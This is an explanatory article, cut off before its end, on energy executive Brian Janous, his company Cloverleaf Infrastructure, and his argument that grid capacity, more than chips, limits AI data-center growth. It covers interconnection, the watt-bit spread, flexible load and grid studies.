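# Brian Janous on electricity limits to AI data-center growth

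## Who is Brian Janous, and why does the grid matter to AI?

Brian Janous, an American energy executive, argues that AI companies run short of usable grid power before they run short of chips. He says better use of the existing grid would relieve the shortage faster than private gas plants would.

Janous's view carries weight because he started Microsoft's energy team in 2011 and led it until 2023, as electricity went from a minor expense to a limit on the company's growth. He also has a financial stake in it. In 2024 he co-founded Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which sells "powered land", sites with permits and a secured electricity supply for others to build data centers on. Scarce power makes these sites more valuable. The chip maker Nvidia has owned part of the firm since August 2026.

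### Microsoft, 2011 to 2023

Janous studied finance and philosophy, then joined the energy consultancy Brubaker & Associates. There he prepared testimony for rate cases, where regulators decide what a utility may charge. In Watt It Takes' podcast interview *Cloverleaf Infrastructure Co-Founder and CCO Brian Janous* (2025), he says the work was mundane but taught him that every dollar in the power industry passes through some customer's bill. He also helped companies, including Microsoft, with their first long-term contracts to buy power from particular plants.

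When Microsoft asked Brian Janous in 2011 to start an energy team, he thought it sounded like a dead-end job. He later told Latitude Media that land and power together made up a couple of percent of a data center's cost. His boss guessed that Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, thought about energy for one minute a year.

By the end of his time at Microsoft, Janous managed more than 100 people and a budget of several billion dollars. His biography for the Hidden Forces podcast episode *How to Remake the Electric Grid for AI* lists more than 15 gigawatts of renewable power contracts, which supported Microsoft's pledge to become carbon negative by 2030. It also credits him with helping to choose sites and plan growth for over 4 gigawatts of data centers in more than 40 countries. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or roughly Seattle's peak electricity demand, according to Axios' *Power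 broker in AI boom draws takeover interest*.

Janous tells a story from the spring of 2022 that shows how recently the scale changed. An executive at We Energies, a Wisconsin utility, called to offer Microsoft land that the electronics maker Foxconn no longer needed, with more than a gigawatt of power. Janous said this was too much for a data center. A couple of weeks later, in a meeting about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, he realized what Microsoft could use a gigawatt for, and he called back to ask whether the site was still available. It became Microsoft's campus in Racine.

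In interviews he usually puts the turning point later, at the launch of ChatGPT, and he mixes up the models. In 2024 he told the trade publication DCD that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out six months apart. He later told Watt It Takes that GPT-3 came out in the fall of 2022 and GPT-3.5 the next spring. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. It launched ChatGPT, running on a GPT-3.5 model, on November 30, 2022, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. His memory of a public shock in the fall and a much better model in the spring fits ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out less than four months apart rather than six.

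The difference in pace struck him. His colleagues in the technology industry argued at first about where the chips would come from, and he recalls telling them that they had a power problem. Most utilities were still forecasting modest growth. The first exception he remembers was Dominion, which serves northern Virginia's cluster of data centers and forecast that spring that demand would double in about 15 years. This is his own recollection, told after he had started a company based on this view, but the call about the Wisconsin site suggests that he saw the demand coming before most of the public had heard of OpenAI.

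He left Microsoft in 2023. The energy job had become one of running a large operation, he says, and he wanted to build something.

### Cloverleaf Infrastructure

The industry had long picked sites close to fiber-optic networks, but Janous wanted to pick them for their access to power. A mutual acquaintance introduced him to David Berry, who had co-founded ConnectGen and Clean Line Energy Partners, two developers of clean energy and transmission lines. In February 2024 they founded Cloverleaf with Jonathan Abebe, an engineer who had worked at the Department of Energy and at the wind developer Pattern Energy. Berry became chief executive and Janous chief commercial officer.

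In July of that year, Cloverleaf Infrastructure (2024) announced more than $300 million in commitments from two private equity firms, NGP and Sandbrook Capital, and from its own managers. The founders considered raising a smaller sum first but decided against it, because a utility must do a lot of work before it can serve a gigawatt-sized customer, and Janous wanted utilities to see that there was money behind the request. In *How entrepreneurs put energy-hungry data centers on the map* (Tomich, 2025), Sam Stoutner of NGP says his firm first had to convince itself that the growth in demand was real.

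Cloverleaf secures land, arranges a power supply with the local utility, and sells the site. It does not build data centers, and Janous told DCD that it never will. He sums up the business as buying in dollars per acre and selling in dollars per megawatt.

The first sale came in May 2025, when Vantage Data Centers bought a 1,900-acre project in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Vantage's first phase there is 1.3 gigawatts and costs $8 billion. Bisnow reported that Cloverleaf planned a second project, a campus on more than 1,200 acres in Monroe County, Georgia. Google bought about 950 acres of that land in September 2025 for about $42 million, according to GPB's *Google drops 42 million on Monroe County land for data center* (2025). The article does not mention Cloverleaf, but the site history in Baxtel's *Google* shows that Cloverleaf had taken over the development rights earlier that year.

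By February 2026, Cloverleaf had about 30 employees and was pursuing projects totaling 10 to 15 gigawatts. Axios reported that month that several buyers were courting the company and that a decision could come within weeks. Cloverleaf has not announced a sale since, but on August 21, 2026, it announced a minority investment by Nvidia. Neither company disclosed the terms. Singh's Reuters report, *Nvidia invests in data center developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure*, cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of several hundred million dollars. NGP and Sandbrook still back the company, which Channel Dive describes as employee-owned.

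Cloverleaf has continued to work on new sites. In May 2026 it applied to the city of Piedmont, Oklahoma, to annex and rezone 633 acres for six data-center buildings, according to Oladimeji's *Cloverleaf Proposes 633-Acre Data Center Project in Canadian County* (2026). In November the AI cloud company Lambda said it would use a 1-gigawatt campus that Cloverleaf had prepared in Lowndes County, Alabama, a project Lambda values at $33.1 billion, according to Baxtel's *Cloverleaf Infrastructure*. Inside Climate News' *On the Historic Route From Selma to Montgomery, an AI Cloud Looms* reports that Cloverleaf had asked the local utility for 1.5 gigawatts.

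It is unclear how much powered land the firm has sold. Channel Insider's *Nvidia Backs Cloverleaf as AI Data Center Power Demand Surges* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Cloverleaf has "developed" more than 7 gigawatts, while Oladimeji's *Nvidia Backs Data Center-Powered Land Company Cloverleaf* (2026) says that it has "sold" that much. The August release from Cloverleaf Infrastructure (2026) mentions "multiple GW-scale projects" delivered to customers but gives no total.

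In September 2025, Janous said Cloverleaf had sold about 3.5 gigawatts and would soon sell another 1.5, which makes a total of 7 gigawatts sold at least plausible. But Cloverleaf had closed only one sale by then, Port Washington, and Berry had said that site might need up to 3.5 gigawatts. The totals therefore seem to count what each site could draw once fully built, which is much more than any of them uses today.

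### What he stands to gain

A site with power can sell for many times the price of the land under it. Tomich cites another developer, Diode Ventures, which sold a site in Minnesota to Amazon for nearly ten times what it had paid two years earlier. Janous says the head of land buying at one hyperscaler (a company, such as Google or Amazon, that runs very large data centers for its own services) hears 100 pitches a month for "powered" sites and finds that none of them has solved the power problem. If that is right, a seller who has solved it can charge a great deal. Buyers can afford to pay because of what Janous calls the watt-bit spread, the gap between what electricity costs and what the computing done with it is worth.

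So when Janous says that power is the tightest limit on AI, he is also describing the market for his own product. His preference for the grid over private power plants also serves his business, since Cloverleaf's main asset is its dealings with utilities. He has smaller interests that align with these views. He sits on the board of a company developing superconducting transmission lines and is a senior adviser at Green Strategies, which advises companies on energy, according to Western Washington University's *Brian Janous*.

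However, if utilities everywhere made better use of their grids, as he proposes, power would be less scarce and Cloverleaf's sites would lose some of their premium. He acknowledged to Watt It Takes that the firm exists because of a market inefficiency, and that he does not know whether the inefficiency will last three years or ten. He has also given the data-center industry unwelcome warnings, for instance that governors will turn away its projects before they turn away a factory with 1,500 jobs.

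Nvidia has a different interest, because it can sell only as many chips as there are data centers to house them. As The Next Web's *Nvidia has bought into a third land and power company this month* points out, it therefore gains when sites with power are plentiful. Its investment is decent evidence that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, takes the power shortage seriously. It is weak evidence of which remedy works best, because Nvidia sells the same chips to data centers on the grid and to those with their own gas plants.

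### What the electricity is for

AI companies use their data centers for two kinds of work, which put different demands on the grid. The first is training, in which a developer makes a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers like to put them on one campus, which is much of the reason they want a gigawatt in a single place. The campus can be far from any city. A training run can also stop and resume from a saved copy, though it loses some time, and Janous told DCD that a training site might not need backup generators at all.

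Inference means running a finished model for its users, such as when somebody asks a chatbot a question or sets an agent to work. Operators can spread it over many sites. Demand rises and falls with the users' day, and an interruption is worse than during training because customers are waiting. The line between training and inference has blurred, since developers now train models partly by having them attempt millions of tasks and scoring the results, which uses chips and power much as inference does.

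### How a large customer gets connected

A grid can have plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to take on a new customer. Energy is the total electricity used over time, which utilities measure in megawatt-hours. Capacity is the most a system can supply at one moment, in megawatts.

Take an invented utility whose power plants can supply 1,000 megawatts. Its customers use 600 megawatts on average, but on the hottest afternoon of the year, when every air conditioner is on, they use 950. Engineers call those few extreme hours the system peak. Now a data center asks for 100 megawatts around the clock. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

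- the data center would use 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 megawatt-hours a year;
- the utility's plants could produce (1,000 − 600) × 8,760 = 3,504,000 megawatt-hours more than they do now, four times what the data center needs;
- on the hottest afternoon, demand would be 950 + 100 = 1,050 megawatts, which is 50 more than the plants can supply.

The utility has ample energy, but for a few hours a year it has too little capacity. It can't ignore those hours, because supply has to match demand from one second to the next, grids store little electricity, and a shortfall during a heat wave means cutting off some customers. Utilities therefore build for the peak, plus a reserve in case a plant fails, which would make the real gap wider than 50 megawatts.

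Janous relies heavily on this point. He complains that people assume a data center running day and night needs a power plant that does the same, whereas a grid planner asks how the data center changes peak demand. He is right about one data center, but the argument weakens as more are added. Five would raise the hypothetical utility's average demand to 1,100 megawatts, more than its plants can supply at any hour, so it would need new plants however well it managed the peak.

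The distinction also explains the figures in his Microsoft biography, which are 15 gigawatts of wind and solar contracts and 4 gigawatts of data centers. Over a year, wind and solar farms produce roughly a quarter to a third of what they could at full output, so 15 gigawatts of them yield about as much energy as 4 or 5 gigawatts running constantly. On a still winter evening, they may yield very little.

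Before the data center in the example can draw any power, it has to go through interconnection. The developer tells the utility how many megawatts it wants, where, and by what year. The utility's engineers then model the grid at peak demand with the data center added, and again with an important line or plant out of service. Suppose they find the 50-megawatt shortfall and a transformer at the nearest substation that would overload. The utility lists the necessary upgrades, and the two sides sign a contract over who pays for them, which regulators may have to approve. Equipment orders and construction start only after that, and one late transformer can hold up everything else.

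Getting power is slow at present. Berry told Channel Dive that almost no utility has spare power left, and that gas turbines, transformers and circuit breakers all have long waiting lists. He said a developer can build a working data center in 18 to 24 months, while Tomich found customers looking for sites that could get them running in a few years instead of a decade.

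## Why does Janous think power limits AI growth?

Janous argues that AI companies want power sooner than utilities can deliver it, so for some years they will be able to buy more chips than they can switch on. He does not expect the United States to run out of electricity. "We can always make more," he said in April 2024 on *What Surging AI Demand Means for Electricity Markets*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast.

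### Two-year plans and ten-year projects

Janous says AI companies plan their data centers 18 to 24 months ahead. But if a utility responds to a request by building a gas plant and upgrading a transmission line, the power arrives in five, seven or ten years.

Caroline Golin, who ran energy market development at Google and now works for the power company NRG, described the result when she and Janous spoke to Latitude Media in March 2026. A technology company asks what power it can get in the next two years and is told there is none. Two years later it asks the same question, so it never orders the things that take five years to build.

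Janous told Latitude Media that a developer who picks a site at random may well hear "ten years", but that many other places can connect a data center sooner. The blog post *Ten things I'm thinking about AI part 2* (2025) gives a median wait of four to five years in the United States, but that figure is for renewable and storage projects applying to supply the grid. Data centers, which draw power from the grid, go through a different process. The five-to-ten-year range is mostly Janous's own report of what utilities tell customers.

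### A gigawatt in one place

Training makes the problem harder, because a training campus has to draw a gigawatt from one point on the grid. At the end of the 2010s, a whole cloud "region" (a cluster of data centers that looks like one machine to customers) used a few hundred megawatts. By 2022 Janous, then at Microsoft, was getting what he calls odd questions about how big a single data center could be.

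Few points on the grid can supply a gigawatt. Janous told DCD that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft had all bought land in Ohio and Indiana to be near the 765-kilovolt lines of the utility AEP. Those lines carry far more power than ordinary ones, and AEP has more of them than any other American utility.

Janous admits that the design of training systems is not his field, and later work has weakened this part of his argument. A 2025 report listed in *AI energy use*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI still thinks developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites before they resort to this. So it seems that companies strongly prefer a single huge site but could spread training out, with some drawbacks, if they couldn't get enough power for one.

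### Why better chips do not cut demand

Janous doesn't expect more efficient chips to solve the problem, though people often tell him they will. He gave Latitude Media a hypothetical example in 2024. Suppose Meta finds a place where it can draw three gigawatts, and the next day Nvidia releases a chip that is twice as efficient. Meta could now do its planned computing with 1.5 gigawatts, but Janous says it would build the three-gigawatt data center anyway and have twice the computing power.

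This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use because people would find more uses for the engines.

So far, the data are consistent with Janous's view. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while energy efficiency is improving by roughly 40% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 gives about 1.8, so the power needed to run each quarter's new chips is still growing by around 80% a year. Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* describes a similar finding by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that training new models takes more energy than before, despite efficiency gains.

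However, the Meta example shows that efficiency helps a company that is short of power. With chips that are twice as efficient, Meta's site still uses three gigawatts but gets twice the computing. Janous is right that better chips will not reduce the demand for electricity, but they let AI grow faster than the electricity supply.

### The watt-bit spread

Janous explained the economics in an October 2024 LinkedIn post, according to Latitude Media's *Needing both power and revenue, data center construction faces hesitation*. He based the watt-bit spread on the "spark spread", the difference between a power plant's revenue from electricity and the cost of the gas used to generate it.

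His figures are simple. In late 2024 he told Latitude Media that building and equipping a data center, including the chips, cost about $25 million a megawatt, or $25 billion a gigawatt. The utility's new infrastructure might account for $1 billion of that:

- $1 billion ÷ $25 billion = 4% of the total;
- if the infrastructure cost twice as much, the total would rise from $25 billion to $26 billion, which is also 4%.

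Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the total slightly higher, at $10 billion for a one-gigawatt facility and about $20 billion for its chips. That would make the utility's share closer to 3%.

A buyer in this position should be willing to pay a lot for speed. Suppose the finished data center earned a yearly profit of 10% of its cost. Each year of waiting would then put off $2.5 billion in profit, two and a half times the utility's whole bill. The 10% is invented, but at any profit above 4%, a year of waiting would put off more than the whole bill.

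Janous adds that buyers will pay extra only for a while. He doubts that many would sign up for power at $150 a megawatt-hour for 30 years. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so if the normal price were $75, paying $150 would cost about $660 million extra a year. That comes to $1.3 billion over two years, which is easy to justify if the data center opens sooner, but nearly $20 billion over 30 years.

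The argument is weakest on the other side of the spread, the value of the computing. The 4% figure shows that grid equipment is a small part of the cost, but not that the data center will make money. Shayle Kann, the investor who interviewed Janous, asked whether the AI race had inflated the spread. Janous said this was possible, but he expected power to stay scarce enough to keep the value high, which assumes that demand for AI stays strong.

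Economists can check part of this from public prices. *Bits-to-Watts*, a paper from the United States Association for Energy Economics, gives a method for estimating what cloud companies could pay for electricity from what they charge for computing. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and uses two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. One megawatt-hour runs it for 500 hours, which brings in $1,000, many times the usual price of that much power. This assumes the chip is already paid for. A company still deciding whether to buy the chip would have to subtract its cost and would pay much less for the electricity.

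Some companies do hesitate to promise a utility billions of dollars. Janous explained in late 2024 that they were sure AI would be a huge market but unsure of their own share, as Microsoft had been with cloud computing in the early 2010s.

### Why utilities do not hurry

If buyers value speed so highly, someone should be selling it. Janous told Axios that the obstacle is "more a business problem than a technical problem".

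A utility charges the same for electricity in 2027 as in 2030, so it gains little by delivering early. It also has no reason to keep spare high-voltage transformers. If the wait for a connection grows from two years to seven, the customer bears most of the loss. Janous compares this to lean manufacturing, in which a factory holds as little stock as it can and lets customers wait. AI companies think more like a factory manager who looks for the slowest machine on the line and pays for extra capacity there, because that machine holds up everything else.

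Utilities also can't easily build ahead of demand. Janous told Odd Lots that Nvidia can build a factory for chips it hopes to sell in 2030, but that a utility generally needs a customer to ask for power first, and that regulators who have seen little growth for 20 years are used to turning down large investments.

Kann objected that power plants and lines last for 20 to 40 years, but a utility that starts building now may collect the high price for only two or three years if the shortage ends around 2030. Janous replied that data centers rarely shut down once they open, so the equipment would stay in use, and that customers could pay the extra cost through higher charges in return for early delivery. His advanced grid tariff would put this into practice, but it depends on the data centers still operating and paying long after the rush is over.

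### How long he expects the shortage to last

In late 2024, Janous expected demand for computing to exceed available power through 2030. He assumed power would probably be more abundant by 2032.

In March 2026, Janous said that chief executives of large technology companies and AI developers were still calling to ask whether he had a site that would have power in 12 months. He told them, "No one has power 12 months from now."

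By about September 2026 Janous was less hopeful. He told Latitude Media that companies that had expected a power squeeze in 2027 or 2028 would face the same one in 2029 and 2030, and possibly into the early 2030s. He now expected the squeeze to end a couple of years later, at most, than he had before. In 2024 he had talked mainly about slow utilities and scarce equipment. By 2026 he also gave great weight to local opposition, and he thought much of what the industry had planned for the United States would not get built.

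Janous doesn't say in any of these forecasts how many gigawatts will be missing, so they are hard to score. The forecasts have been consistent, but he has also stood to benefit from a long shortage throughout.

### Requests and projects he does not believe in

Janous thinks the industry's own figures overstate demand. AEP had received requests for 80 to 90 gigawatts by mid-2024, but he said many were "zombie" requests for data centers that would never exist. He put the real demand at over 10 gigawatts, which was still large, since all the data centers in the United States then used about 20 gigawatts.

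Janous said that "two guys with a truck" could hold a place in a utility's queue for $10,000. He wanted utilities to demand proof that anyone asking for a gigawatt had access to billions of dollars.

The queues have grown since. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking about 226 gigawatts of requests from large users in late 2025, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Generate Capital's *Slop, affordability, reforms* (2025). Data centers made up 73% of the requests. If they also made up 73% of the power requested, they wanted about 165 gigawatts in Texas alone. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Most of the Texas requests can't be real, at least not on the dates the developers gave.

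He is just as doubtful about supply. In March 2026 he counted 60 to 80 gigawatts of announced energy megaprojects, such as a $33 billion, nine-gigawatt plan by SB Energy in Piketon, Ohio. He said they had developers and willing lenders, but no customer had signed a 20-year contract to buy the power, and he was not convinced anyone could finance them.

Nobody can tell from announcements how large the power shortage is without knowing how many of the announced data centers and power plants will never be built. Counting those data centers makes the shortage look worse than it is, while the loss of those plants actually worsens it.

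### Does power run out before chips?

The best-known evidence for Janous's view comes from Microsoft, his former employer. On a podcast in late 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was not the supply of chips and that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". But Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) gives a fuller version, in which Nadella also says that he lacks "warm shells", or finished buildings ready for chips, and that the difficulty is getting construction done fast enough close to power. So Microsoft lacked places to put its chips partly because of electricity and partly because of slow construction.

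Chips were scarce at the same time. *Ten things I'm thinking about AI part 2* reports that SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory used in AI chips, had sold all it could make through 2026, and that Nvidia had a reported order backlog of $500 billion. It still treats energy as the tighter limit. But companies would be unlikely to order so many chips if they expected to leave them unused. Janous told Odd Lots in 2024 that every chip Nvidia could produce would be bought and plugged in. If that were true, chip supply would be limiting AI growth.

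Epoch AI has published arguments on both sides. Its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that power would probably be the first limit on larger training runs, followed by chip manufacturing, the same order Janous gives. In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is, in the subtitle's words, "less of a bottleneck than you think". fullmetalresearcher, who cites the newsletter in the essay *The real bottleneck*, points out that companies spending enormous sums on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

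Janous agrees with that completely, since it is the same idea as the watt-bit spread. He disagrees about how quickly the money produces power, and thinks the way utilities set prices keeps the money from having much effect. The obvious counterexample is Elon Musk's company xAI, which Latitude Media's *The great electron race* credits with bringing huge amounts of computing and power online in record time in 2025, using its own power plants. Janous's claim that nobody has power within 12 months therefore makes most sense as a statement about sites that a developer could buy with a grid connection.

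If a lack of electricity were holding the whole industry back, growth should have slowed, and by one measure it has. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The slowdown could be due to a lack of electricity, but it could equally be due to limits on chip production or the difficulty of sustaining sixfold growth from a larger base.

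These figures also count chips sold, some of which may not be running. Epoch AI gets its 30 gigawatts by multiplying the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for cooling, servers and other equipment, so the chips in Nadella's inventory would count in full.

The size of actual sites is a better test. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for the largest AI data center, measured by the power available to its computers, had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Some developers are therefore finding power for much larger sites. But the record reflects only what the most successful company can do, and plans can far exceed what has been built. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate program would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running at the time.

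Labor and money may also limit growth. Golin says capital is not a problem but the country lacks the skilled workers to build power plants, and Janous warned in 2024 that people were underestimating the labor needed for giant data centers in remote places. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion, or 2% of the country's GDP, on computing clusters in 2026. That does not look like a shortage of money, though smaller developers need a committed customer before they can borrow. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), which looks at deals from late 2026, treats customer commitments and financing as part of the same problem as access to power.

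This evidence supports a narrower claim than Janous makes. Power has held back particular companies and sites, including Microsoft's, and a power shortage probably takes longer to fix than any other. The evidence does not show that the industry as a whole has run out of power before chips.

### What a shortage would do to AI

Limited power would most likely delay data centers, which matters a great deal to the companies building them. If the record for the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, a data center designed to match the record but delayed by 20 months would open at a quarter of the size of the new leader. The delay would hurt the company more than it would hurt AI in general, because a rival with enough electricity could still build.

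Higher infrastructure costs should do less to limit growth. By Janous's figures, tripling what a company pays for the utility's infrastructure would raise the total cost of a gigawatt of data-center capacity from $25 billion to $27 billion. Few companies would cancel a project over that increase if they expected the project to be profitable.

Some of the growth could also move abroad. Janous was impressed by a pitch to build data centers on unused industrial sites in Mexico, and he says interest in the Middle East cooled after the war with Iran began. He also says China does not have America's trouble building big things. After a tour of China's AI centers, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). Moving data centers abroad changes little for the world as a whole, but it could matter more than the delay to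 American officials who want to stay ahead of China.

Janous does not predict a hard ceiling on AI, and the evidence for one is thin. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that power would be the first limit on training runs, but that they could still grow by 2030 about as much as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, from August 2025, is more cautious. It forecasts growth by 2030 that the grid may not be able to supply, especially at the upper end. A company short of power could still spread a training run over several sites, and each new generation of chips would give it more computing from the same power.

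## How does he propose to connect data centers sooner?

Janous wants utilities and developers to cover a new data center's demand during the few hours when demand on the grid peaks, instead of building a power plant to match its use all year. He told Latitude Media in 2025 that the shortage is of capacity, not energy.

If he is right, anything that supplies or frees up power in those hours can replace a new power plant. A transmission line can bring power from a region with some to spare, and a battery can supply power stored the night before. Janous would combine a dozen such measures if necessary. He expects this to be faster than building a plant because many of the parts already exist, and cheaper because there is less to build.

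### Finding 200 megawatts

In the same interview, Kann gave the example of a developer who wants to build a 500-megawatt data center at a site where the utility can supply only 300 megawatts. The developer would need another source for the remaining 200.

One option is to build a gas plant at the data center and run it only when the site would otherwise draw more than 300 megawatts from the grid. The plant would have to be somewhat larger than 200 megawatts in case a generator failed. Janous agreed that this would work but questioned whether it was the fastest way.

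A battery on either side of the meter could do the same job. Supplying 200 megawatts for four hours takes 800 megawatt-hours of storage, enough for a hot afternoon but not for a cold spell of several days. For longer spells, Janous looks to companies such as Form Energy, which makes batteries that can discharge for days.

He thinks a virtual power plant would be quickest, since it mostly uses equipment that people already own. The developer or utility pays nearby customers to use less electricity when demand peaks, and the utility counts the reduction as capacity. If each household cut its use by one kilowatt, it would take 200,000 households to free up 200 megawatts, though a few large factories could replace many of them. Kann knew of nobody who had connected a data center this way, but Janous said Cloverleaf was "pretty close" on a couple of projects.

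Grid-enhancing technologies help when the power lines are the problem. A line can safely carry more current when wind and cold air cool it, but many utilities use a fixed limit that assumes hot, still weather. *The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), a report by the consultancy Brattle Group, says the Pennsylvania utility PPL gained 15% to 17% more capacity by adjusting the limit to actual conditions. Suppose the lines into Kann's site can carry 1,300 megawatts and other customers use 1,000 of them at peak. A 15% gain would add 195 megawatts, nearly all of the data center's shortfall. But the gain is smallest on hot, still days, when demand often peaks.

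Utilities don't always welcome these ideas. Janous says the first objection he hears to a virtual power plant is that it gives the utility nothing to build and earn a return on. He replies that it is a bridge that lets the utility gain a large customer years earlier, keep that customer for decades, and still build for it later.

### How far a data center can flex

The data center could also cut its own electricity use, but Janous doubts that owners will often switch off such expensive hardware. In 2024 he told Latitude Media that nobody would run a training system only when the wind blows, though the system might avoid peak demand for a few hours a year. An AI operator later told him that it wanted no surprises. It said it would rather shut down for a week than for a few hours every afternoon, which fits poorly with a plan based on brief cuts during heat waves.

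Data centers have some slack. One operator told Kann that its sites used only 40% to 50% of their rated power on average over a year. Most cloud data centers also have diesel generators for outages, but air-pollution permits limit how long the generators can run.

Janous's main precedent is Dublin. By his account, data centers used almost 20% of Ireland's electricity, nearly all of it around Dublin, and the grid operator was preparing to stop connecting new ones. Microsoft and others persuaded it to connect data centers that could stop using grid power when asked. Janous says every new one there now has a gas generator for this purpose. Dublin therefore supports the gas-plant answer to Kann's question, but it is little evidence of whether AI companies will turn their computers down.

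More recently, NVIDIA (2026) reported testing flexible computing at five commercial data centers over the previous year with Emerald AI, a startup whose software adjusts computing work to the grid's needs. The two companies planned to use the system at commercial scale later in 2026 at an NVIDIA research center in Virginia. The announcement gives no figures for how much power the five sites cut or for how long, and both companies are selling the technology.

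Google has gone beyond testing and signed contracts with utilities to provide flexibility in return for a faster connection, as Hledik and colleagues note. This is close to the trade Janous proposed in Dublin. A company would be unlikely to sign if it expected the cuts to be ruinous.

### How much room is there?

Janous says a study from Duke University explains his view well. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated how much new demand the American grid could take on if the new customers cut their use at peak times. They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid operators, which together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. For each operator, they:

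1. took the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could serve in each season;
2. added a constant new load to every hour;
3. counted everything above the seasonal limit as power the new customers would have to give up;
4. adjusted the new load until the amount given up, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen share of what those customers could have used.

The results depend on how much the new customers are willing to give up:

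| Share of energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 gigawatts | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Most of the cuts are partial. Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy equals shutting down completely for 22 hours, but the cuts in the study are spread over 85 hours. At the 0.5% level, the new customers keep at least half their power in 155 of the 177 hours with cuts.

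That leaves 22 hours a year of deeper cuts. If demand from existing customers matches the old record, new customers have to stop drawing power from the grid altogether, because none is left under the limit. A data center that can slow its computing only a little would need batteries or generators for those hours. Norris and colleagues count the use of batteries and generators as flexibility too.

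The study may understate the room for new demand in one respect, since utilities keep reserve plants beyond what they need for a record peak. But it leaves out transmission limits, and the researchers warn that their totals are not an accurate estimate of what could connect. The room is also small compared with what large users have requested. At the 0.5% level, the study finds room for 10 gigawatts on the Texas grid, where requests total about 226 gigawatts.

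Of the two studies, only Duke's arrives at roughly 100 gigawatts, though the Brattle report is often treated as a second source for that estimate. Stephen Lacey, who hosts another of Latitude Media's podcasts, described it that way in March 2026, and Janous said the number seemed "right on".

Hledik and colleagues modeled an imaginary utility with a peak demand of 3,000 megawatts. It takes on 1,000 megawatts of new demand, half from a user like a data center and half from electric vehicles and other smaller users. If the utility builds for all of it in the usual way, its average price rises from 14.0 to 14.2 cents a kilowatt-hour. If it uses its existing system better, the price falls to 13.5 cents, and the new customers can connect in one to five years instead of five to ten. Scaled up to the whole country, customers' savings from the lower price would total $110 billion to $170 billion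 over ten years.

Much of this follows from the assumptions. The report assumes that half of the data center's 500 megawatts needs no new infrastructure, because the site can flex or supply itself. It also gives the utility 500 megawatts of batteries, controllable appliances and similar resources. These count for 90% of their size when the utility is short of power plants, but only 25% when it is short of transmission. The measures would therefore replace:

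- 250 + (90% × 500) = 700 of the 1,000 megawatts of new power plants;
- 250 + (25% × 500) = 375 of the 1,000 megawatts of new transmission.

The utility would still need more than half of the new transmission, which can take as long to build as a power plant. The faster connection times are therefore most believable where existing lines have spare capacity. GridLab and the Utilize Coalition, a group formed to promote better use of the grid, commissioned the report. The report describes itself as a proof of concept and says each utility needs its own analysis.

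### Capacity in the wrong place

Lacey raised a related objection with Janous, crediting it to the research scientist Xiao Wang. If a one-gigawatt data center opens in one place, cutting a gigawatt of demand elsewhere may not help, because the power lines between the two may already be full.

By Brattle's percentages, covering 200 megawatts in Kann's example would take roughly 222 megawatts of batteries and appliances if the utility were short of power plants (200 ÷ 0.9), but 800 megawatts if it were short of transmission (200 ÷ 0.25). Golin, the former Google energy executive, thought a utility that knew its grid well could do better, perhaps using two megawatts for every one it needed. She recalled a Google project of several gigawatts that could not connect for lack of 200 megawatts. The utility had never discussed such a problem at length with a customer before. After talking with her,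 it said that investments in three parts of its local network might free up that much.

Janous accepts the objection and says this is why siting matters. Cloverleaf first models how power flows through the transmission system, then looks for points where a large customer could draw more, and only then studies which resources could fill the gap. He suggests that developers who think they must build a gas plant may be "building a data center in the wrong place".

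This is good advice for a single developer, but it makes the national figure less useful. Some of the 98 gigawatts must be in places where the lines are full, and developers will compete for the rest. That may already be happening near Oklahoma City. *Data center plans converge on single OKC metro power corridor*, in the Oklahoma City Free Press, describes a planned 345-kilovolt line, which the regional grid operator chose to relieve possible congestion on the city's western side. Cloverleaf and another developer, Beltline Energy, have both proposed data centers in the area.

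### Port Washington and Piedmont

The best example of Cloverleaf's method is Port Washington, the Wisconsin site it sold to Vantage, which is now part of OpenAI's Stargate program with Oracle. Janous said in March 2026 that the site relied on 1,500 megawatts of wind, solar and storage as "part of its capacity stack", the resources the utility counts toward meeting the site's peak demand.

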